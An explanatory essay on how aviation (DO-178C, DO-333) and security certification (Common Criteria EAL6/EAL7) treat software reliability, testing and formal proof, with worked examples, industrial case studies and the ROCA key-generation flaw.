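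The main dispute is over the assumption that the chance of failure stays constant. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it can run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program contains a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, after 65,535 successful runs with no sign of the fault. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions for using the constant-probability model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to test date-dependent software without sampling the dates on which it will run.

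Littlewood and Strigini make the stronger argument. A program with the leap-day fault still fails at some frequency in use, although the examples show how a careless test can mislead. Testing can also establish that a failure rate is below a modest limit. The software in the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by statistical testing. By the formula above, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. The target of 10⁻⁹ is therefore meaningful for a flight-control program, but nobody can show before the aircraft enters service that the program meets it.

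### Development assurance levels

Regulators responded by keeping the target and leaving software out of the calculation. In its 1988 circular, the FAA explained that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors remaining in software after development and testing. It directed applicants to DO-178, the software guidance published by the American standards body RTCA. In the current edition, DO-178C (2011), RTCA warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. RTCA also declines to endorse methods of predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The FAA still relies on development assurance in its 2024 circular.

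Each assurance level from A to E has its own list of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of which checked independently | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision taken both ways |
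| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement executed |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The last column describes structural coverage. Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Unexercised code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

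The valve program's main line makes a good example. It trips if the pressure is above 70 bar, or if it has already tripped and nobody has pressed reset. One test would execute that line, as level C requires, and two would produce both outcomes, as level B requires. Level A needs four:

| Pressure above 70? | Already tripped? | Reset pressed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Tripped |
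| No | No | No | Not tripped |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not tripped |
| Yes | No | No | Tripped |

The top two rows differ only in whether the program had already tripped, and their outcomes differ. Other pairs of rows isolate the effects of the reset button and the pressure in the same way. But a program with the not-a-number fault passes all four tests, because the fault is a missing check and coverage measures only written code. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs, which would catch the fault if a tester thought of a dead sensor.

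From level B to level A, the permitted likelihood of the failure condition falls by a factor of 100, while the list of objectives grows by two. Most of the extra rigour comes from independent checking and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). RTCA does not claim that these additions make software a hundred times safer, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much such practices improve the chances of success. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate levels C and D with failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, but call these allocations speculative.

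Littlewood and Strigini point out that reviews and coverage measurements support confidence that a program has no faults, but do not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. Under DO-178C, the assessor does not have to quantify that confidence, and the authority accepts completed objectives instead.

### What the accident record supports

The best argument for this arrangement is that it appears to work. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft accident came from failed verification. Daniels and Tudor are more careful. They report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software that was supposed to follow DO-178B, the 1992 edition, failed to implement its requirements. Where software did contribute to an accident, it had followed requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

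In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw. Its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust, which help an aircraft stop, because a requirement allowed them only when both main landing-gear legs registered weight. Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in 2007 after the pilot pulled only one thrust lever into reverse, knowing that the other engine's reverser was out of order. A requirement prevented either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or reverse. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX also did what its requirements specified. In all three cases, more testing against the requirements would only have confirmed that the software met them.

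This pattern is credible, but it depends partly on definitions. If the valve program held the valve open because of a dead sensor, investigators could blame the programmer for omitting a check or the specification for not mentioning dead sensors. The count also excludes in-flight upsets that ended safely, and Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software contributed to some of them. They also have a stake in the question, since Tudor's company sells a formal verification tool.

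Littlewood and Strigini say that to credit DO-178 with the low accident rate, its defenders would have to show that most critical systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. A post in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* puts the demonstrated failure rate for critical computers on aircraft like the A320 at about 10⁻⁸ per hour, after hundreds of millions of hours. That is impressive, but still ten times the target. The A320 also entered service in 1988, before DO-178B existed, so not all of its record can count in favour of that edition.

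The software also worked alongside backups and, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, trained pilots. Authorities investigate incidents and order corrections, sometimes grounding the fleet. Accident statistics therefore mostly record the software failures that got past these protections. For example, if backups and pilots dealt with 99 out of 100 dangerous software failures, an accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be compatible with a software failure rate of 10⁻⁷. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service greatly improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying.

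The record is still good evidence that DO-178 software is not bad. If the software failed dangerously every few thousand hours, crews would have reported many incidents, and some would have ended in crashes. But the record cannot show that software developed the same way would be safe enough without the backups, pilots and corrections.

Regulators disagree about how far to rely on development assurance. According to Daniels and Tudor, one of whom was present, EASA told a meeting that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. EASA promotes dissimilar software as a further protection but does not require it. Daniels and Tudor trace EASA's position to a draft that it never formally issued and a withdrawn FAA position paper, and they find that the studies cited there do not support it. Those studies leave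 the benefit of dissimilar software uncertain, but they do not show that development assurance is enough on its own. In 2022 the FAA and EASA were still trying to reconcile their positions.

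## How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

Engineers usually meet the checking objectives in DO-178C by reading documents or running tests. DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published in December 2011, lets them meet many of these objectives with a proof instead. Each proof counts only toward the specific objectives it meets. If engineers prove that the valve program's code complies with its detailed requirements, they may skip the tests they would otherwise have run to meet that objective. They still cannot put a failure rate for the program into the fault tree, however good the proof is.

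### From alternative method to accepted method

The 1992 edition, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative to the usual methods. Joyce (2011) explained in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the applicant had to convince the authority that a proof deserved credit. One user complained to the standards bodies that nobody had objective criteria for evaluating a project that used formal methods.

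RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, decided in 2005 to give the problem to a subgroup. Its members came from the FAA and EASA, from manufacturers such as Airbus and Dassault, and from companies that sell verification tools. *DO-178C*, an account by a subgroup member (Cofer, 2012), gives the committee's strategy as "Don't raise the bar" and "Don't lower the bar". A proof had to be at least as good as the evidence it replaced, but did not have to be better.

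Much of the interest in proof came from the cost of testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), an article by engineers from Airbus, Dassault and the toolmaker AdaCore, among others, says projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. The typical ratio may be lower, since *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018), an account of Airbus's methods, puts verification at about 70% of development costs, or a little over twice everything else.

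DO-333 covers three families of formal analysis. Deductive methods derive a property from the code by logical steps, as in the short proof for the valve. Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and produces a counterexample if the property fails. However, there can be too many states for a computer to explore. Abstract interpretation runs the program on ranges of values instead of single values. It may overestimate a range and raise a false alarm, but a sound analyser never misses a value that could occur.

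An applicant may use formal methods for a few objectives or for most of them. They fit easily into the checks on requirements, design and source code, because DO-178B already accepted analysis there. In 2010, while their subgroup was drafting the supplement, Brown, Delseny and colleagues explained in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that compiled code was the hardest part of the guidance to write, because DO-178B envisaged only testing for it. They also pointed out that proof suits requirements containing "always" or "never" better than testing does.

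### What makes a proof acceptable

The applicant has to show that the notation has an exact mathematical meaning, that the method of analysis is sound, and that every assumption is justified. If a tool performs the analysis, the applicant may also have to qualify it by producing evidence that it is dependable enough for this use.

Cofer worked through these conditions for software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. The engineers wrote the high-level requirements in English and then restated them in a temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Their detailed design consisted of graphical models, which they checked against 563 properties using a model checker. One of the five components had about 10³⁷ possible states. The engineers found 98 errors in the process.

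The logic has a published definition, and translating the graphical models gave them an exact meaning too. As evidence of soundness, Cofer cited the literature on the model checker's algorithms. Independent reviewers compared each formal statement with the English original, which no tool can do because the English has no exact meaning. Brown and colleagues warned that this review may be difficult if the two versions differ too much.

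Formal models also leave out detail, but the omissions must not make it possible to prove something that is false of the real system. Joyce gives the example of a power supply with three inputs. Inputs x and y can each turn the power on, and z turns it off. If an engineer simplifies the model by deleting y, the tool can prove that the power stays off after z until the next x, which is false of the real supply. A conservative model would allow for the power coming on at other times. The engineer could then prove less, but everything proved would be true of the real supply.

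Joyce thought some of these conditions would be hard to apply, because it was unclear what evidence of soundness an applicant should give an authority, or how anyone would show that a formal model is a conservative version of an informal document. Engineers also often use deliberately non-conservative models during development because they are good at exposing bugs, but applicants cannot use those models to claim this credit.

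### Checking the tools

Tool qualification has its own standard, DO-330, with five levels of rigour that depend on how the applicant uses the tool and on the assurance level of the software. Formal tools had rarely been qualified when NASA commissioned the study described in *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. Between 2014 and 2016, the contractors simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2.

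*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) also explored avoiding most of the problem by having the model checker write out a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. The applicant would then qualify the certificate checker instead of the model checker. This is attractive because checking a finished proof is usually trivial for a computer, even when finding it is very hard. If a bug in the model checker produced a bad proof, the certificate checker should reject it.

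Routine qualification is also tedious. The applicant qualifies a tool for particular settings on one kind of computer, with a specific operating system and libraries. Brahmi and colleagues report that these combinations multiplied at Airbus, which had to keep or emulate obsolete computers for old projects or pay for expensive migrations. Airbus's newer system detects when a tool isn't qualified for a combination and runs the qualification tests automatically.

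### One function, from requirement to proof

In DO-178C's terms, a high-level requirement for the valve program might be "the valve closes when the pressure is too high." The low-level requirements specify what each function in the code must do. An engineer who plans a proof writes each function's requirements as a contract, with a precondition that must hold when the function starts and postconditions that must hold when it finishes.

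```
requires  0 ≤ p ≤ 200
ensures   tripped = (p > 70) or (old tripped and not reset)
ensures   hold = not tripped
reads     p, reset, old tripped
writes    tripped, hold
```

The programmer then writes the function:

```
if (p > 70)       tripped = true;
else if (reset)   tripped = false;
hold = !tripped;
```

The code is structured differently from the contract, so it is not obvious that they agree. A deductive tool works out what the contract requires on each path through the code and compares that with what the code does.

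| Path | Value the code gives to "tripped" | Value the contract demands |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 70 | True | True, whatever happened before |
| 70 or below, reset pressed | False | False |
| 70 or below, reset not pressed | Old value | Old value |

The values agree on all three paths, and the last line of code satisfies the remaining postcondition directly. An automatic solver would prove this instantly. Loops are harder, because the tool cannot determine how many times the program will repeat them. An engineer usually has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass.

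The precondition exposes the dead-sensor fault because a not-a-number value fails the test 0 ≤ p ≤ 200. The proof does not cover a call with that value, so somebody has to show that no such call occurs. If the engineers also prove the code that reads the sensor, the tool cannot complete that proof until the code checks for bad readings. If they instead assume that the sensor always delivers a number in range, a reviewer has to notice that the assumption is wrong. In Airbus's 2018 process, people still had to review some preconditions.

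Airbus used additional tools to justify other assumptions behind its proofs. For example, one analyser rules out arithmetic overflow, and another shows that rounding errors are small enough for the prover to treat the computer's floating-point numbers as real numbers.

### Keeping the property through compilation

The aircraft runs compiled code, which the standard calls executable object code, and a compiler can introduce errors. An applicant who proves a property of the source code therefore has to show that it also holds for the compiled code. DO-333 calls this "property preservation".

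For the proofs on its aircraft up to the A350, Airbus analysed the compiler's object code, including the effects of the compiler's settings. Engineers can make this analysis easier by avoiding language features that are hard to trace and by choosing settings that preserve the structure of the source. Qualifying the compiler would be more direct, but Moy and Ledinot say this is rare because of the effort involved.

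AdaCore proposed an argument that takes less work for SPARK, its language and toolset for proving programs. The developer runs the integration tests, which exercise the assembled software, with the contracts compiled into the program as run-time checks. If the compiler had broken a proved property, a check would very probably fail. The developer then runs the tests again without the contracts and confirms that the outputs are identical (Moy, 2017, *Formal program verification in avionics certification*).

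This argument relies on testing again, and it has a gap. Suppose the compiler turned every "greater than" into "greater than or equal to". It would make the same mistake in the function and in the live check, so the two would agree at exactly 70 bar, and removing the checks would change nothing. Only a test at exactly 70 bar, with an expected result derived from the requirements, would reveal the error.

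The C compiler CompCert comes with a formal proof that the compiled code keeps the meaning of the source. Brahmi and colleagues reported that Airbus was moving it into operational projects for this reason, and expected it to remove the need for the usual tracing of compiled code at level A. A year earlier, Moy had thought that no reasonable approach could give enough confidence that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. His conclusion looks too general, at least for programs in C. SPARK programs are in Ada, which CompCert does not compile.

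### What replaces structural coverage

Engineers who test the valve function must measure structural coverage. They cannot measure it for a proof, because a prover does not execute the code, but a proof could still miss some of the problems that coverage exposes. DO-333 therefore replaces the measurement with four objectives, numbered 5 to 8 in its Table FM.A-7.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | For the valve function |
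|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage of each requirement | The proof covers every case, and every assumption behind it is justified | Readings really do stay between 0 and 200 |
| Complete set of requirements | Every input condition has a specified output, and every output has specified input conditions | The contract fixes "tripped" and "hold" for every reading and reset |
| No unintended dataflow | Outputs depend only on the inputs named in the design | "Hold" does not also depend on a forgotten maintenance switch |
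| No unidentified dead or deactivated code | Developers have found and dealt with code that can never run or that they have switched off | No leftover branch for a pressure both above 70 and below 60 |

Brown and colleagues say that an applicant who cannot show that the requirements are complete has to go back to structural coverage. Completeness here means only that the requirements fix the outputs for every permitted input, so the valve's contract would still be complete if the pipe burst at 65 bar. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

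Finding dead code requires a review or some other analysis that is not formal. No tool can decide for every possible program whether a given line will ever run. A tool that flagged all dead code would also flag much live code, so any practical tool has to miss some dead code. That makes it unsound for this purpose, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source code to look for unreachable lines.

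Joyce worried that this part of DO-333 could cancel much of the benefit. He doubted that existing tools offered a practical way to find unintended functions, and without one an applicant might have to do almost as much testing as before. The subgroup had also concluded that an applicant could establish coverage of a component by proof or by testing, but not yet by a mix of both. Airbus adapted by choosing a method for each function. In its newer process, a configuration file records whether engineers prove a function or test it to the coverage criterion for its level.

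### The tests that remain

Even the most thorough use of proof does not replace every test. Brown and colleagues wrote that "testing will always remain mandatory" and that it would be the primary means of checking compiled code. The proof of the valve function assumes that the processor, the sensor interface and the timing work as the model describes. Engineers check these assumptions by running the software on the flight computer or an accurate simulation of it.

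On Airbus's first projects, unit proof replaced unit tests, which check single functions against their low-level requirements. The high-level requirements were still written in ordinary language, so engineers checked them by integration testing. They also tested timing and hardware behaviour this way. But some formal tools work directly on the compiled program, and Airbus earns credit for using them to calculate a safe upper limit on a program's running time or stack memory use, which tests can only sample.

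### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began transferring formal tools from research to its development teams in 2001, and used a prover called Caveat on the A380 in 2002. An engineer wrote the low-level requirements as contracts, a programmer wrote the C code, and Caveat tried to prove that each function met its contract. Caveat also extracted the data flow from the code, and engineers compared it with the design. They then examined whatever the tool had failed to prove.

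DO-178B was still in force, so Airbus had to present unit proof as an alternative method and work out the terms with the authorities. Joyce understood that persuading them was "not a trivial matter". The authorities did give credit for unit proof, and Airbus went on to use it for parts of the critical software on the A400M and the A350. The best-known example of a proof replacing tests in an airliner therefore predates DO-333, the supplement that made the practice official.

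Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, even counting the extra work on compiled code, mainly because engineers could rerun the proofs when the software changed. They give no figure for the saving. Brahmi and colleagues, also writing from Airbus, found that up to 2018 formal techniques had made only a limited difference to industrial efficiency, because engineers had to prepare the inputs by hand, the older testing systems were incompatible, and the tools did not work well together.

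Airbus responded by having engineers write the whole detailed design in formal languages. Software then turns each contract in the design into either a proof task or most of a test. Brahmi and colleagues estimated that engineers could prove about 90% of the code, and that about 90% of the proofs would run automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. If these proportions apply evenly, automatic proof would cover about four-fifths of the code. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but had not achieved this. The engineers were confident of a 50% gain on the two medium-sized projects then using the process. They had no definite measurements yet, so the 50% is a forecast by people who designed the system.

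From 2004, Dassault's engineers experimented with a different use of proof on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. They tried to prove robustness, the software's ability to keep working when its inputs are abnormal. A code generator produced the C code from graphical models, in units averaging about 50,000 lines. The engineers had to prove a few hundred assertions, mostly that a number stayed within a given range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and a deductive tool proved the rest.

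An expert needed about a person-month to set up the analysis, and the team that checked the models could then usually rerun it without help. The manual method took about a person-month for every release, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, less any time the expert spent on major changes to the algorithms.

In the Dassault work, proof mostly replaced human analysis, although Moy and Ledinot present it as replacing robustness testing. Dassault had already decided that testing these assertions would be costly and inconclusive, and its engineers had been justifying them by hand. The work is good evidence that proof can save effort on repeated checks, but it does not show that proof is cheaper than testing.

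### Why few projects have used it

In February 2017, five years after the supplement's adoption, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. NASA had already tried to help by commissioning worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system and describe the evidence each would produce for a certification authority. The examples are not a complete certification effort, so they could not show how an authority would react to a real application.

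Basic questions were still coming up three years later. Someone in industry asked why Table FM.A-6, which lists the objectives for compiled code, had no additional objective on the use of formal methods when the earlier tables did. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies, answered in *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) that the objective is number 10 in Table FM.A-7. Experienced applicants and assessors would presumably have known this. When few projects apply, few assessors gain experience with proofs, which makes the next application riskier for the company that submits it.

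Skills are also scarce inside companies. At Dassault, finding the extra assertions the analysis needed took deep knowledge of both the flight-control model and abstract interpretation. Cofer listed "applicants with sufficient expertise" under the heading of keeping the bar high enough, so the committee seems to have accepted that some companies would not qualify. A company that already has test equipment, qualified test tools and trained testers would have to pay for new tools and training before it saved anything.

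Supporters reply that these are mostly start-up costs. Proof tools have become much more automatic, and applicants can begin with a few functions. By 2017 AdaCore had written a detailed process for using SPARK under DO-333 and discussed it with the FAA and EASA. Moy, who managed the product, said that the authorities now looked favourably on such applications. Brown and colleagues expected formal models to save more effort than they took to write, because engineers would find errors earlier. The 98 errors found in the cockpit display software make this plausible, but Cofer did not report what finding them cost or how many a conventional review would have caught.

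The reply is convincing for companies that maintain one program through many releases, as Dassault does, but less so for a company that certifies a product once. Applicants also get no extra credit for the stronger evidence that proof provides. A proof that covers every permitted input satisfies the same objective as tests that cover a tiny fraction of them, so proof has to cost less than testing to be worth choosing.

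An applicant cannot use even a complete set of proofs to meet the 10⁻⁹ target or to justify removing a backup. An authority could in principle give proofs this extra credit by accepting them as grounds for a very low failure probability, but the contract, its assumptions, the prover or the compiler could still be wrong. Such errors are systematic failures, which aviation regulators decided not to quantify.

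## Formal proof at the highest Common Criteria levels

Formal proof is optional for aircraft manufacturers, but some levels of security certification require it. The Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, require formal models with proofs at the top two of their seven levels. Few products have reached those levels. The proofs cover the product's design, and the standard does not require a proof that the running code matches that design.

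### How an evaluation works

A developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and its security objectives. The developer then picks functional requirements from a catalogue of standard sentences with blanks to fill in. *Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, gives the example of a requirement for what a product does when its log of security events is full. The developer chooses whether the product ignores new events, prevents them or overwrites the oldest records, and can add another action, such as raising an error.

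An accredited laboratory examines the evidence and tests the product. A national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate.

How much evidence they need depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL). The Common Criteria (2022) define the levels as follows:

| Level | Official description | Attacker the product must resist |
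|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic (evaluators search only for publicly known weaknesses) |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

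Common Criteria levels measure how rigorously someone has checked the claims in a product's security target, so a product with modest claims can have a high level. People often read the levels as a measure of security, which Beckert and colleagues call a misunderstanding.

A plus sign means that the developer has added requirements from higher levels. Developers of smart-card chips commonly aim for an EAL4+ that includes the standard's strongest vulnerability analysis, which EAL7 also requires. Such a chip has to resist the same attackers as an EAL7 product, but the evaluation requires much less evidence about its design.

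### What becomes formal at EAL6 and EAL7

EAL5 asks for semi-formal descriptions, which in practice are usually diagrams in a standard notation. Mathematics becomes compulsory at EAL6.

| Layer | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy model | Not required | Formal, with a proof | Formal, with a proof |
| Functional specification (what each external interface does) | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, plus a formal version |
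| Design of the main subsystems | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, plus a formal version |
| Design of individual modules | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal |
| Source code or chip layout | Mapped to the design for a sample | Mapped to the design in full | Mapped to the design in full |

The security policy model defines what "secure" means for the product, and the developer must prove that the product cannot reach an insecure state. Suppose a smart card holds a banking app and a bus-ticket app, and neither may read the other's data. The proof needs two steps:

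```
secure(s):  in state s, an app can read an object only if it owns the object

1.  secure(initial state)
2.  if secure(s), and any operation takes the card from s to t, then secure(t)
```

By induction, every state the card can reach is secure, however many operations it performs. The valve program's proof worked in the same way.

This proof does not yet cover the product's real commands. At EAL7 the developer therefore writes a formal functional specification, which describes every security-relevant command the card accepts, with its parameters, effects and error messages. The developer must prove that this specification corresponds to the policy model, and then that the formal design of the subsystems corresponds to the specification. If all these proofs are correct, the subsystems as designed will not give the bus-ticket app access to the bank's data.

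A formal proof spares the developer little other work. Under DO-333, a proof can replace tests, but EAL7 requires more testing than EAL6, and evaluators must confirm all of the developer's test results instead of a sample. Beckert and colleagues think formal verification could replace functional testing altogether, but the standard's levels do not allow that substitution, and a developer may not claim a level without meeting all its requirements.

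### How evaluators check a formal model

DCSSI, the French agency then responsible for certification, explained its procedure in *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008). The developer hands over the source of the model, the proofs, a written explanation and access to the proof tools.

The evaluator first gathers the scientific literature on the method and looks for known pitfalls, such as ways to introduce a paradox. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the assumptions contradict each other, the tool could prove the card secure whether or not it is. The evaluator then reruns the proofs and checks any paper proofs by hand.

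Choosing what to prove takes more judgment. The evaluator draws up an ideal list of properties for the product and compares it with the developer's list. The developer has to justify the differences. The evaluator also looks at the requirements the developer left out of the model, and fails the product if any contradicts the modelled behaviour.

The developer must also justify every assumption behind the proofs, including those hidden in how the model is built. Suppose the card model identifies each app by a number. If a user deletes the banking app and the card gives its number to a new app, the card treats the new app as the owner of any data the banking app left behind. The proof still succeeds because the model represents both apps as one. A reviewer will find the problem only by asking whether the card reuses numbers.

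Finally, the evaluator checks the argument that the model and the functional specification correspond. At EAL6 this argument can be semi-formal, so the evaluator has to check it by reading it systematically. At EAL7 the formal parts of the specification need a formal proof, which the evaluator can rerun.

The certification body makes the final decision, and DCSSI openly allows it to relax the laboratory's verdict. It may consider models it accepted in the past, and even whether the modelling is worth its cost to the developer, provided that the developer commits to doing better next time. This flexibility is probably necessary because few companies have mastered the technique, but it means that the amount of proof behind the term "formally modelled" can vary.

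International guidance leaves plenty of room for such national practice. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' manual, has less than a page on checking the formal functional specification that EAL7 adds, compared with about six on checking the semi-formal version.

### The gap between design and code

Beckert and colleagues draw the required documents as a chain from the security problem down to the implementation, with a question mark on the last link. The lowest layer the standard specifies is the "implementation representation", usually source code or a chip layout, and the standard does not settle how this relates to the product that runs.

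The link above it is also weak. The developer maps the design to the source code, but the Common Criteria (2012) describe this mapping as an index for the evaluator. Evaluators may sample the code, because examining all of it is "likely impractical in almost all cases". If a programmer forgot the ownership check in one function of the card's software, every required proof would remain valid. Testing might catch the mistake, but nobody has to derive the tests from the formal model. DO-333 is stricter here, since an applicant who proves something about source code must show that it still holds after compilation.

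The early smart-card proofs did not extend to the source code. Gemalto, a large card manufacturer, modelled its Java Card virtual machine, the program that runs apps on a card, at four levels of detail. Most of the effort went into proving that the functional specification corresponded to the policy model. Gemalto applied all the formal methods that EAL7 requires, but the product was certified only at EAL4+ because EAL7 also requires much other work. The Mondex electronic purse had earlier reached the top level of ITSEC, the European predecessor of the Common Criteria, with proofs on paper.

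Researchers later rewrote the Mondex protocol in Java Card and proved that code correct. One of its methods raises an error when the card's log is full and leaves the card's state unchanged. Beckert and colleagues point out that someone would still have to show that every logged event passes through that method.

Thales bought Gemalto in 2019 and has since proved properties of the source code itself. *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) describes the work. The program has about 8,000 lines of C, for which engineers wrote about 40,000 lines of formal annotations. They also stated 50 general security properties, such as limits on who may write to an object's data. A tool inserted checks for these properties wherever they applied, adding another 700,000 lines.

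There were about 80,000 separate statements to prove. Software proved 99% of them automatically, and engineers wrote scripts to prove the remaining thousand or so. The full proof takes about five hours to rerun.

Thales's approach removes most of the chain, because the evaluator no longer has to compare several models with each other. In evaluations with the French laboratory CEA-Leti and the national agency ANSSI, which took over from DCSSI, the correspondence between the security mechanisms and the model was straightforward to follow. However, the model contains all the complexity of the code. Engineers also had to alter some code because the proof tool could not handle it. In Djoudi and Kosmatov's simplified example, one function is assumed to receive a valid reference.

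This closes much of the gap that Beckert and colleagues found, but the proof still depends on the compiler and the chip working correctly. Attackers can make a smart card's chip skip an instruction by shining a laser at it. If the chip skipped the ownership check, the firewall would fail even if the code were correct.

### Attackers do not have a failure rate

Nothing in an evaluation corresponds to aviation's 10⁻⁹. A card might have a fault that one input in 10¹⁸ triggers. In a machine that receives random inputs, that fault would be negligible. An attacker who knows about it will send that input the first time. Backups also lose much of their value, since the two safety valves that fail together by chance once in 7,000 demands may fail together whenever someone wants them to. (Estimates of harm from AI systems have the same difficulty where people misuse the systems deliberately.)

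Evaluators instead estimate how much an attack would require of the attacker, called its attack potential. The *Addendum to CEM* from EURO-MILS, a European research project, lists the five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The evaluator gives each factor points and adds them up.

Suppose someone wants to keep the gas valve open by replacing the controller's program through its maintenance port. When an expert first works out the attack, it takes up to a month, some restricted design documents, several days near the controller and specialised equipment. If the expert then publishes the method, a competent technician can repeat it in a day. On the general scale that evaluators use for most products, the two attacks might score as follows:

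| Factor | Before publication | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month | 4 | Up to a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** | | **8** |

A product resists basic attackers if its easiest successful attack scores at least 10. The threshold is 14 for enhanced-basic attackers, 20 for moderate and 25 for high. The same controller, with the same proof about its original program, could meet the requirement for EAL5 but not EAL6 if its easiest successful attack scored 21, and would fail even at EAL1 if that attack scored 8.

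(Smart cards have their own scale, which scores the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.)

The points are a convention, so an attack that scores 20 is not twice as hard as one that scores 10. The factors also leave out how many people want to attack the product and how motivated they are. Converting a score into a number of break-ins per year would therefore require information that the evaluation does not provide. Scoring gives laboratories a common way to argue about attacks, but only those they have thought of.

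### ROCA

In 2017 researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found such an attack. Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplied a software library that generated RSA keys, which protect signatures and encrypted messages. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers whose product forms the public key. Infineon's library used a shortcut to find primes quickly, and all of them had this form:

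```
p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)
```

M is a fixed, known number, the product of the first several dozen primes (the first 126 for a common 2,048-bit key). Only k and a vary, so the prime has far fewer possible values than it should, even though it looks random.

A computer can detect the flaw from the public key almost instantly, because the product of two primes of this form also leaves a power of 65537 as its remainder on division by M. An attacker can then recover the primes without touching the card, using only the public key, by trying possible values of a and applying a known mathematical technique to find k. The researchers estimated that this would take about 140 years on one processor core in the worst case for a 2,048-bit key, which an attacker could shorten to days by renting thousands of cores.

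Devices had used the library since at least 2012, including products certified at EAL5+. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them. The flaw became known as ROCA, short for "return of Coppersmith's attack".

ROCA is evidence against the evaluations, which missed the flaw despite years of expert review. It is weaker evidence against formal proof, because EAL5 does not require it. But a proof of the usual kind would probably have missed the flaw too. The minimum scope that European certifiers have since set for formal models of smart-card chips covers only memory management and code loading, not key generation. A model that did include key generation might assume that the library returns a suitable random prime, an assumption that was false here. To catch the flaw, someone would have had to specify how unpredictable the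 primes must be and then try to prove that the shortcut met that specification.

### Few products at the top

Compulsory proof is older than the Common Criteria. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The highest class, A1, required a formal model of the security policy, a formal top-level specification and a proof that the two were consistent. The link to the code could be informal, so the gap that Beckert and colleagues describe already existed.

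Honeywell's SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in 1984, and only a few products followed. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a secure kernel for its VAX computers, aiming for A1, but cancelled it in 1990 before selling it. Class A1 required the same security functions as the class below, so buyers paid for a stronger argument that those functions were correct, and they usually waited longer for the product.

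The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC in the late 1990s, and some researchers hoped that certification would bring program verification into wide use. By March 2010 over a thousand products had certificates, but Beckert and colleagues counted only three at EAL6 or above, all of them hardware.

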